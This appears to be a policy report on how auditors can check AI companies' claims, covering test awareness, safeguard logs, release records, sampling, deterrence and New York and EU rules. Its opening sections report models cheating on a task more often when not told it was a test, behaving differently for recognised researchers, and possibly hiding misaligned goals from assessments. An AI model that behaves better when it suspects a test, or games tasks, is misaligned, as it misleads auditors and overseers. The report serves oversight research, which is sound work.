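A model's ability to recognise a test matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line at the start of the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the difference between the two versions is large.

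*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, since the episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model suspected it was supposed to refuse a task but did it anyway.

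*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites a 2025 study that compared how often 25 models complied with requests with and without apparent observation. The rates differed by more than 1% for only five of them. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that models' behaviour changes little when they say they suspect a test. These results are a good reason not to assume that every model behaves differently when tested. They are less reassuring about new models, given how differently two successive versions of Fable behaved.

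Anthropic's own figures suggest the problem is growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. But cheema objects that the company says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers can't use the 43% figure alone to correct the test results for this awareness.

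Repeating a test does not remove this problem. An auditor who reran peralice's task with the benchmark label should get about 7% every time. That would show that the company had not invented its number, but the rate without the label would still be 34%. The bias can also run the other way, as a model may behave worse in a simulation if it recognises that nothing there has real consequences. At least one outside evaluator has decided that its results were too unreliable to use. Heidari and colleagues report that the evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research.

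A model's behaviour can also depend on who runs the test. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the same tasks with different users' names and email addresses. When the name belonged to a well-known AI researcher, Claude reported less confidence in its own behaviour, by 1.4 percentage points on average. For one Anthropic researcher, the drop was 5 points, and the model was also less suspicious of that person's borderline requests. The newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in less than 3% of their reasoning. An auditor who logs in with a recognisable name may therefore see different behaviour from what customers see.

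Auditors can run each test with and without obvious test cues and report both results. They can also replay real requests or observe the model in ordinary use. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that auditors must find a way to sample the model's behavior without the model detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the lab where Zhong and colleagues did their study, replies that sampling ordinary conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors need both ordinary samples and deliberate tests, because ordinary use shows how the model usually behaves, but rare dangers may appear only when someone provokes them.

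### Whether a safeguard is running

A company can offer a statement from its head of safety or a screenshot of its settings page. The best record would be an attested, witnessed log of the filter's decisions, which the auditor could reconcile with a separate count of all requests. Few auditors will find such a log today, but auditors can test the filter by sending dangerous requests from ordinary accounts at unpredictable times.

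Each request has to be one that the filter should block but the model would answer. Otherwise a refusal might come from the model, and the auditor would learn nothing about the filter. A four-hour gap in filtering is 1/180 of a 30-day month, so the auditor needs 538 requests at random times for a 95% chance that at least one falls in the gap. One request every four hours would cover the month with only 180, but staff could learn the timetable and switch the filter on for each request. Neither schedule helps if the filter is off only for certain customers.

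An auditor cannot verify this claim by confirming the model's weights alone. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so the weights don't show which product's safeguards a customer had.

Standing instructions are a similar problem. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X went wrong three times after someone changed its instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third, according to Chauvin and colleagues. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an identity test that reliably detected hidden instructions telling a model to ignore its safety rules, although it missed some 8-bit versions of models. *API-TAIL*, however, treats default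 instructions as a legitimate difference between providers. An auditor checking instructions should therefore choose a test that is sensitive to them.

Some safeguards are easier to observe than others. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its system card disclosed that Anthropic would alter certain requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. The essay *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that Anthropic dropped the practice within 48 hours after a strong reaction. The safeguard now visibly passes such requests to an older model. An outside auditor can count these handovers, but silent alterations are harder to detect because they only make the answers slightly worse.

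### What went into training

For training, a company's self-declaration is a summary of the data and sometimes a figure for the computing used. Auditors can roughly check the computing figure against cloud bills, electricity use and the logs of training jobs. For example, if 10,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for 30 days, the total would be about 10^25 operations. If the company had declared half that, the auditor would ask it to account for the rest.

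Claims about training data are harder to check. The industry association Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to review dataset licences and contracts with data suppliers. These documents can show that the company had the right to use a dataset, but not that it used nothing else. Proofs of training would be a better record, but nobody can yet produce them for a leading model's whole training run.

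Recalculating part of the work is more practical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes this for customers who have a provider adapt a model. The customer repeats selected blocks of the recorded training in a trusted execution environment and checks that the results match, within a tolerance for rounding. Even if they match, the provider may have done further training that it did not record.

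### Whether security controls work

Companies often offer outside evidence for their security claims, because accountants and certification bodies already audit information security. A SOC 2 Type II report, for example, contains an accountant's opinion on whether controls worked over a period of months. An AI company's auditor should still check the report's scope. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines include checking whether earlier audits covered the systems for training and deploying models, since a report on the company's office network provides little evidence about who can copy the weights.

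The auditor can then check the list of people with access to the weights against staff records, and trace a few known weaknesses from discovery to repair. The best evidence comes from hiring specialists to try to break in. If they succeed, the claim that the controls work is false, but a failed attempt shows only that this team could not get in with the time and methods it had. A foreign intelligence service may have more time and more methods. The test also cannot rule out that an intruder has already taken the weights without leaving a trace.

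### Whether staff followed the release procedure

A company may publish a safety policy describing what should happen before a release, then claim that it did happen. An auditor can test that claim by tracing one release through the company's records.

| Date | Record | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Safety policy | Was this version in force on 9 March? |
| 20 February | Test plan | Did staff set the pass mark before seeing any results? |
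| 3 March | Test results | Do they cover every test in the plan and give the model's fingerprint? |
| 6 March | Approval | Did the right person sign, and had that person received the results? |
| 9 March | Deployment log | Does the fingerprint match the tested model's? |

Suppose the last two fingerprints differ because engineers trained the model for another two days after the tests. Every document is in order, but nobody tested the model that customers received. An auditor who checked only that each document exists would miss this.

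The auditor also needs to check dates, because a company that controls its own files can backdate an approval. A witnessed log would be the best protection. Without one, the auditor can look for copies held outside the company, such as an email to an outside tester or a record at the cloud provider.

Interviews help explain what the records leave out. Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". Kim and colleagues' method begins with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage. Auditors then ask each group a separate set of questions, including leaders, developers, users and people affected by the system.

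When checking a release, the auditor might separately ask the person who signed the approval and the person who ran the tests what worried them most. If the tester describes a problem the signer has never heard of, the procedure failed even though the signature is genuine. Staff can be mistaken or afraid to speak, so interviews are better for finding out where to look than for deciding whether a claim is true.

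### Sampling from a list

A company may make hundreds of small releases a year, too many for an auditor to trace, but the auditor can check a random sample. If 5% of release records break the rule, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records all comply is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 records, this is about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

If all 59 are fine, the auditor can say that a violation rate of 5% or more is unlikely, but not that there were no violations. Rarer violations require much larger samples:

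| Share of records that break the rule | Random records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Sampling is a poor choice for major releases. If a company made 40 of them and only one broke the rule, the auditor would have to check 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Checking all 40 would take little more work.

The calculation also assumes that every release is on the list. Suppose the company made 1,000 releases, 50 of which broke the rule, and it gives the auditor a list of the other 950. The auditor's chance of finding a violation falls from 95% to zero, and checking all 950 records would not help. If the company removes only 40 of the 50, a sample of 59 still has slightly less than an even chance of finding one of the remaining ten.

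The auditor therefore has to test the list before sampling from it. Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, auditors obtain a full inventory of models and compare it with training logs, stored model designs and the systems that put models into service. To find releases missing from the list, the auditor has to start with what was on the servers and look for it on the list, because looking on the servers for each listed release shows only that the listed releases are real.

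All these sources may belong to the company, so an outside source is valuable. Hourly monitoring of the kind Chauvin and colleagues tried could provide one. If monitoring detected a change in a model on 14 May and the company has no release record near that date, the auditor can ask what caused the change. The cause may be innocent, such as new hardware, but the company did not choose the dates the auditor asks about.

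### Whether undisclosed models or training runs exist

Claims of absence are hard to verify because the auditor's list may be incomplete. An auditor can confirm that a model exists by seeing it, but confirming that no other model exists requires knowing every place where one could be and having a method that would find it there. The company's self-declaration is typically a signed statement that it has disclosed everything. The best record is the full account of computing power that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-3, ideally from meters that the company does not control.

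Companies often make the weaker claim that they looked for a problem and found nothing. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, for instance, reports no evidence of a critical way round Fable 5.1's safeguards. An auditor can check this kind of claim because the search leaves records. The claim's value depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a secret training run. If a search that would detect such a run half the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the search would detect it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

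*Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, quotes two related claims by Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic's assessment had found "no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in the model, and the second is that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The first claim gives little assurance without the second. But the second is also a claim that something is absent, in this case an ability to deceive, and it becomes harder to support as models get better at recognising tests.

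### Whether the system is safe

A company usually supports the claim that its AI system is safe with a risk report or a safety case. An auditor cannot settle this claim by checking records, because it is about how the system will behave with new users, attackers and tools. The best an auditor can do is check each piece of evidence, look for gaps in the argument, and ask specialists to challenge it.

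Testing is of limited use when the feared event is rare. By the sampling arithmetic above, an auditor would need about three million trials to test for an event that happens once in a million uses. Those trials would also have to resemble future use, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Safety judgements can also change as new information arrives. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. An auditor could have checked every document behind the earlier assessment and found them all accurate. Acknowledging the uncertainty makes the new assessment more honest, but readers still have to take Anthropic's judgement partly on trust.

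### The claims compared

The ratings below assume an auditor with good access to the company in December 2026. An outsider with only a customer account could check much less.

| Claim | Usual self-declaration | Best checkable record | Rating | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model is deployed | Model name | Attestation or proof of inference tied to the tested fingerprint | Checkable now, for sampled answers | Answers outside the sample; later changes |
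| A safety test had this result | System card | Attested test run, or the auditor's own rerun | Checkable now | Whether the test was good; behaviour outside tests |
| A safeguard is running | Signed statement or settings page | Attested, witnessed log matched to all requests | Partly checkable | Short gaps; special customers; unlogged routes |
| This data and computing power went into training | Training summary | Proof of training; meters and bills for computing | Partly checkable; data rests largely on trust | Other data; unrecorded training |
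| Security controls work | Security policy | Independent control tests and attempted break-ins | Partly checkable | Better attackers; past theft without traces |
| Staff followed the release procedure | Safety policy and statement of compliance | Dated approvals in a witnessed log, tied to fingerprints | Checkable now, for releases on a tested list | Missing releases; whether the approver understood the evidence |
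| No undisclosed model or training run exists | Signed statement of full disclosure | Independent account of all computing power | Resting on trust | Hidden sites; small training runs |
| The system is safe | Risk report or safety case | None for the whole claim; records for parts of the argument | Resting on trust | Future uses, attacks and failures |

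## When is a company's own declaration enough?

Checking every statement an AI company makes would cost too much, and some statements have no records an auditor could check. A self-declaration can be enough if little harm would result from a false one, if customers can easily test the claim themselves, or if a company that lied would probably be caught and lose more than it gained. Claims about a leading AI company's safeguards seldom meet any of these conditions today.

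### The case for declarations

A manager who knows the facts can sign a declaration the same day at little cost, whereas even the shallowest audit of a frontier system takes weeks and costs several hundred thousand dollars. The difference matters most to small firms. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues for common technical standards for AI, but accepts that the cost of meeting them can shut out small companies and entrench large ones.

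A declaration also requires a company to disclose little. Its head of safety can state that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons without explaining how the filter recognises them.

Some claims depend on judgement. If a company states that its release tests covered the most serious dangers, a log can show which tests staff ran but not whether they chose the right ones. If the company also signs an explanation of the choice, critics can at least challenge its reasoning.

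The best argument for declarations is that someone can be held liable for them. A server log may show that a filter was off without showing that anyone lied. If a named executive signed a statement that the filter was on, a court can ask what the executive knew and punish a lie. But the court needs evidence that the statement was false, which the declaration doesn't supply, so liability works best alongside records and is a poor substitute for them.

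### What records add and what they cost

Records can reveal honest mistakes as well as lies. The head of safety signed a false statement in good faith because they did not know about the two-day repair, so no penalty for lying would have prevented it.

A checkable record is also useful to people who distrust the company. An ordinary log is little help in a dispute with the company that wrote it, so Oswal and Cadeddu want customers to check exported records with a tool that runs outside the company's systems.

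Records in a common format are also easier to compare than declarations, for which each company chooses its own words and measures. Wasi and colleagues propose a machine-readable label on which every company would report bias, energy use and the sources of its data. The energy figure would have to come from a stated task on stated hardware, so that a buyer's software could compare two products.

Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge the drawbacks of their own system, which approves and records what AI agents do. Every action has to wait for approval, every agent program needs an extra component to establish its identity, and agents have to stop work if the approval system breaks down. Much of this burden comes from controlling the agents, so a system that only kept records should be less of a burden.

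Detailed logs also create privacy and security risks. A full log of a filter's decisions contains customers' requests, so a thief who copied it could learn about illnesses or business secrets. A company can reduce the risk by recording less. When an agent attempts an action that Oswal and Cadeddu's software does not recognise, the software stores the names of the fields, such as "amount", but not their contents. An auditor can then see that the agent tried to make an unfamiliar kind of payment, but not how large it was.

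Records tend to cover what is easy to measure. A company could fill in the three main parts of Wasi and colleagues' label fully and accurately without telling readers whether its model can help design a weapon. If buyers choose by the label, managers have a reason to improve the numbers on it and neglect what it leaves out.

A precise record can also inspire too much confidence. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certificates for AI systems based on a bundle of hashed, timestamped documents. Before scoring a system, software would check that every required kind of document was present and that its hash was correct. Saparning expects this to prevent "paper compliance". It would stop companies from omitting documents or editing them later, but the bundle may include the company's own legal declarations, and a correct hash doesn't show that a declaration is true.

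### An accuracy claim put to the test

Workado sold a program that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the Federal Register (2025) notice of the case, the claim covered all types of text from generative AI programs. In April 2025, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found the program to be 53% accurate on general-purpose content. At that rate, a customer who checked 1,000 such texts would get about 470 wrong results, compared with 20 at the advertised rate.

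The FTC also alleged that Workado's model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. If so, even an accuracy figure that held for student essays would mislead someone checking a blog post.

The case suggests that being easy to test does not ensure that a claim is true. Anyone with a collection of texts of known origin could have tested the program, yet the claim went uncorrected until a regulator acted. Customers of an AI company are in a worse position, because they cannot test whether a filter ran last month. Still, this is a single case that the agency chose to bring, so it cannot show how often AI companies' claims are false.

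The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado settled without formally acknowledging wrongdoing, CyberScoop reported. The order bars Workado from claiming that its detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado must keep that evidence and file four yearly compliance reports. The terms the FTC lists include no fine for the original claim, but each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

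This is a weak deterrent to other companies, because a first false claim may lead to little more than embarrassment and lost sales. But it is a good rule for declarations, because it lets a company vouch for itself only once it has the evidence.

### New York's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, companies must commission an outside check but can decide for themselves whether the duty applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for example because its score outweighs every other criterion. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its procedures.

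In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each, in October and November 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers with open jobs in New York.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have concluded that theirs fell outside the law, and some may have posted the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers who complied but not those who failed to. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them, which an outsider had no way to check. The employers in the sample were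 mostly firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so the 5% who posted an audit is not an estimate for the whole city.

The audits that employers did post were suspiciously favourable. They report impact ratios, which compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but only nine of the 386 posted ratios were that low. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

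Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers held back bad results, but the law gave them a reason to. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result doesn't violate it, but posting one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. One employer had removed its report before the study began, but other people had archived a copy, which showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. Like the customer who had downloaded the filter log, they could show what the company had published.

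Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every public report they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports covered 116 bias audits. Even these are hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What the city has done since

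For two years, the city did little to check employers' decisions about whether the law applied to them. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the agency enforcing the law was not expert in AI and had received no new resources for the task when the law passed. Mayuga added that the agency had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

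The lack of complaints was poor evidence of compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work. State auditors had made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Candidates may also not know that a tool has assessed them.

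The state auditors then repeated the agency's review of 32 companies' posted audits. The agency had found one problem, and the state auditors found at least 17 potential ones. Some of the 17 may not be violations, but the gap is large for two reviews of the same companies' public material. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the agency did not consistently consult the city's technology office when deciding whether the law covered a tool.

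The agency accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration would help an inspector judge whether a tool is in scope by showing how much weight a recruiter gives to its score.

The agency now has more money and a more combative commissioner. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) reported a budget of about $78.5 million and authorisation for 561 staff, the most in the agency's history. Its list of recent actions against delivery apps, restaurants and other businesses included none under Local Law 144. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described a city AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised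 companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it places no new duties on private employers. The city relies on declarations internally as well. According to a state audit covered by City & State (2026), city agencies themselves report which AI tools they use.

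### How much AI companies disclose

Leading AI developers leave much out of their voluntary declarations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale for what they disclosed about their models and practices. The average was about 40, down from 58 in the 2024 edition, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and the addition of new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power and what happens once people start using their models.

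IBM's score suggests that much of this secrecy is a choice. But IBM's models are less capable than the leading companies' models, so it has fewer dangerous details to protect. The index also measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true, so a company could raise its score by publishing unchecked declarations.

### When does lying stop paying?

A company that cares only about money will lie if it expects to gain by it. Lying stops paying when

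chance of an audit × chance that the evidence exposes the lie × penalty > gain from lying.

Suppose a company could save $1 million by leaving its filter off at busy times and claiming it was always on. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Bare declaration | Witnessed log |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that the evidence exposes the lie | 5% | 60% |
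| Penalty | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected penalty | $250,000 | $3 million |
| Gain from lying | $1 million | $1 million |
| Does lying pay? | Yes | No |

An auditor who has only the declaration will probably discover the lie only if an employee talks. Auditing more often hardly helps, because even if every claim were audited, the expected penalty would only equal the gain from lying. At the original audit rate, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million to deter the lie. With the witnessed log, a penalty of about $6.7 million would deter it at that rate, as would the original penalty if one claim in 12 were audited.

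The 60% chance of exposure depends on the company often deciding to lie only after the log has recorded the truth. If the company rigged its logging software beforehand, that chance might fall back to 5%, and the company could again expect to gain by lying unless the auditor had evidence from outside that software.

False alarms weaken the deterrent because honest companies sometimes pay the penalty too. If auditors using the witnessed log would wrongly condemn an honest company 2% of the time, lying raises the chance of condemnation in an audit by only 58 percentage points. The expected cost of lying then falls from $3 million to $2.9 million. This weakens the deterrent only slightly, but unreliable evidence could remove most of the incentive to be honest.

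Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine under Local Law 144 at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the state auditors were right about all 17 problems, the city's reviewers caught about 6% of them. An employer certain of a review every year would then face an expected fine of at most about $32,000. This estimate is rough, partly because the law doesn't make clear whether the daily fine applies per tool, per applicant or per job posting. But a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than even the maximum fine, so an employer with a bad audit could easily decide that it was cheaper not to disclose it.

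The threat of a penalty may not deter a false declaration, even when the evidence would expose it. A company close to bankruptcy has little reason to fear a fine it could never pay, and a company that expects to win a race for a valuable market may accept a large fine. A penalty also cannot undo the damage if an unfiltered model helps someone build a weapon. When a false claim could lead to harm that serious, someone should check the evidence before the model is released.

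### Signed declarations with spot checks

A company can sign a declaration for every release and let an auditor choose a few at random to examine. This suits claims that are numerous and similar, if good records exist and the penalty for a false claim is large compared with the gain from it. In the invented example, the auditor would need to check slightly more than one claim in 12 if the company kept a witnessed log, but spot checks would be nearly useless without one.

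Checking only some of the declarations saves work mainly for the auditor. The company still has to keep evidence for all of them because it cannot know which ones the auditor will pick. If the company decides which of its systems the declarations cover, the auditor should also check a few of the systems it left out. For example, New York's inspectors could visit some of the employers who say Local Law 144 does not apply to them.

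Major releases are the exception. A single false declaration about one could be disastrous, so an auditor should examine them all.

### Confidential review with a public summary

Confidential review, which financial auditors already practise, suits claims that depend on expert judgement or on evidence too dangerous to publish. For a safety filter, the reviewer could question its designers and report whether their reasoning is sound.

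Requiring employers in New York to submit audits to a regulator in confidence, rather than post them, might also have given them less reason to hide a bad audit. But rejected candidates would lose evidence they might need in court, so the regulator would have to be willing to act on the audits it received, and the city's record before 2026 makes it risky to rely on that.

The public has to trust the reviewer, which is reasonable only if the company cannot choose a friendly reviewer or edit the conclusions. The summary, like any audit report, should state what the reviewer examined and what the company withheld.

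### Sealed commitments

A company can also commit to its evidence before a release and reveal it only if a dispute arises. It writes a full test report, adds a long random number and hashes the two together. It gives the hash to an outside witness and keeps the report and the number secret. If someone later sues, the company hands both to the court, which checks them against the hash.

The random number prevents guessing. If the sealed record contained only the word "on" or "off", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

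The company could still cheat by sealing two reports, one flattering and one damning, and opening whichever suited it. The witness should therefore accept only one commitment for each release and number it. The rules also have to count a failure to open the report against the company, because otherwise its safest option would be to delete a damning report and claim to have lost it.

Sealed commitments work well when the secrets are valuable and disputes are rare, as long as a court or regulator can demand the contents. They take little work because most are never opened, but that also means they don't help catch faults before they do harm. They are mainly useful as a record of what the company had on file at the time. If a filter later fails and the sealed report describes that weakness, the company cannot claim that nobody knew.

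## What evidence do laws, standards and voluntary agreements require?

Most rules for AI companies rely on the company's own declaration and require it to keep supporting records. The rules differ in who may inspect those records, whether an outsider must review them before a release, and what consequences the company faces if its declaration is false.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

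The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as biometric identification, hiring, education, credit assessment and policing. Annex I lists laws for products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery. A general chatbot is on neither list unless someone adapts it to a listed use, though its underlying model may fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI.

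The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association. Ghanem and Al-Bander think buyers and insurers could use the delay to compare voluntary audits.

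Once the duties apply, the company that provides a system must put it through a "conformity assessment" before selling it. Under internal control, one of the two main procedures, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and no outsider takes part. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces this procedure.

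Under the other procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines both and keeps the quality system under surveillance afterwards. It can also ask for the training and test data, run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's, and, as a last resort, obtain access to the model.

The European Commission's *Article 43* summarises which systems take which route:

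| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider fully applied the official technical standards | Provider chooses between internal control and a notified body |
| Biometric system for which those standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied | Notified body |
| Other Annex III uses, including hiring, education and credit | Internal control |
| AI in a regulated product | Whichever route the product's own safety law sets |

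(If the EU has issued "common specifications" to fill a gap in the standards, a biometrics provider can apply those instead.)

A program that ranks job applicants will therefore be able to enter the European market without outside examination, whereas New York's Local Law 144 already requires an outside bias audit of many such programs. The Commission may later move other Annex III uses to the notified-body route, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies exist. For products, however, the Omnibus moves away from outside assessment. Under the amended Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), manufacturers do not have to choose an outside assessor merely because a product contains a high-risk AI safety component.

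Ghanem and Al-Bander rate internal control P1 and a notified body P3 on their scale of who controls the auditor, which is too high for both. Under internal control, the people who built a system may also assess it, which would be P0. A provider may choose any notified body and normally pays its fees, which is P2 by the paper's own definition. P3 fits only biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, because a public authority acts as the notified body for those systems.

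### What the provider must keep

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the Act's requirements. By drawing it up, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance. The Act also requires records to back the declaration:

| Record | Minimum time the provider keeps it | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, quality-system documents and any decisions by a notified body | 10 years after the system goes on the market | National authorities |
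| Declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market | National authorities, importers and distributors |
| Logs the system generates automatically | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months | National authorities that give reasons for their request |

The difference in retention periods could matter in a dispute. Suppose a hiring system malfunctions in January 2028 and a rejected applicant sues a year later. The provider must still hold its declaration that the system met the rules, but it may have deleted the log that could show that it did not.

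Even if a log survives, it may be weak evidence because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, the Act requires automatic logging but not logs that expose tampering. A provider can therefore comply with an E1 log that its own engineers can rewrite. If outsiders countersigned the log's root, it would rise to E2.

Importers and distributors check the paperwork but do not have to test the system. An importer verifies that the provider carried out the assessment and drew up the documentation. A distributor looks for the declaration, the instructions and the CE mark, the symbol of conformity on products sold in the EU. These checks are more likely to reveal a missing document than a false one, but importers and distributors must hold a system back if they have reason to think it breaks the rules.

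Customers can learn something from the CE mark, too. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

Under New York's hiring law, nobody can count the employers who decided that they were not covered. The EU AI Act makes exemptions easier to check. A provider that concludes its Annex III system is not high-risk must still register itself and the system in an EU database, so regulators can see who claimed the exemption and examine a sample.

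A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but planned changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as one if the provider described them in the original documentation. This is sensible for small adjustments, but it means a certificate could cover a system whose behaviour has changed a good deal since anyone examined it, so the notified body needs to look closely at the planned changes.

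### What a false answer costs in Europe

A provider that breaches its high-risk duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving an authority or notified body incorrect or misleading information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. (Small companies face the lower figure in each pair.)

The smaller fine for misleading an authority creates an incentive to lie. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion has broken the rules and receives a request for information. It risks a fine of €300 million if it answers truthfully, and both fines, totalling €400 million, if it lies and the authority finds out. Considering only the maximum fines, lying carries the lower expected fine if the chance of discovery is below 75%. Real fines depend on the circumstances, including how far the company cooperated, and the company would also lose customers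 if the lie became public. But an authority will struggle to detect lies that often if it can obtain only records the company can edit.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models answer to the Commission rather than to a notified body. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the criteria or of learning that it will. The company's own figure for training computation therefore initially determines whether the stricter rules apply, although the Commission can designate a model that nobody reported.

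Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a report on each model for the Commission's AI Office, describing the risks, the tests and the safeguards. Signatories also promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. They may skip this if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators and failed to appoint any. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days.

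The second exception allows for the shortage of qualified evaluators. But the company sets the pay, access and freedom to publish, and an unattractive offer is likely to fail. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms of any call for evaluators that found none.

The code's external evaluators also have a narrower task than auditors. They test the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but do not have to determine whether staff followed the company's own procedures. For the example claim, they could report how well the filter worked on the version they received, but not whether it stayed on for customers.

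Signing is optional, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show compliance in another way. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

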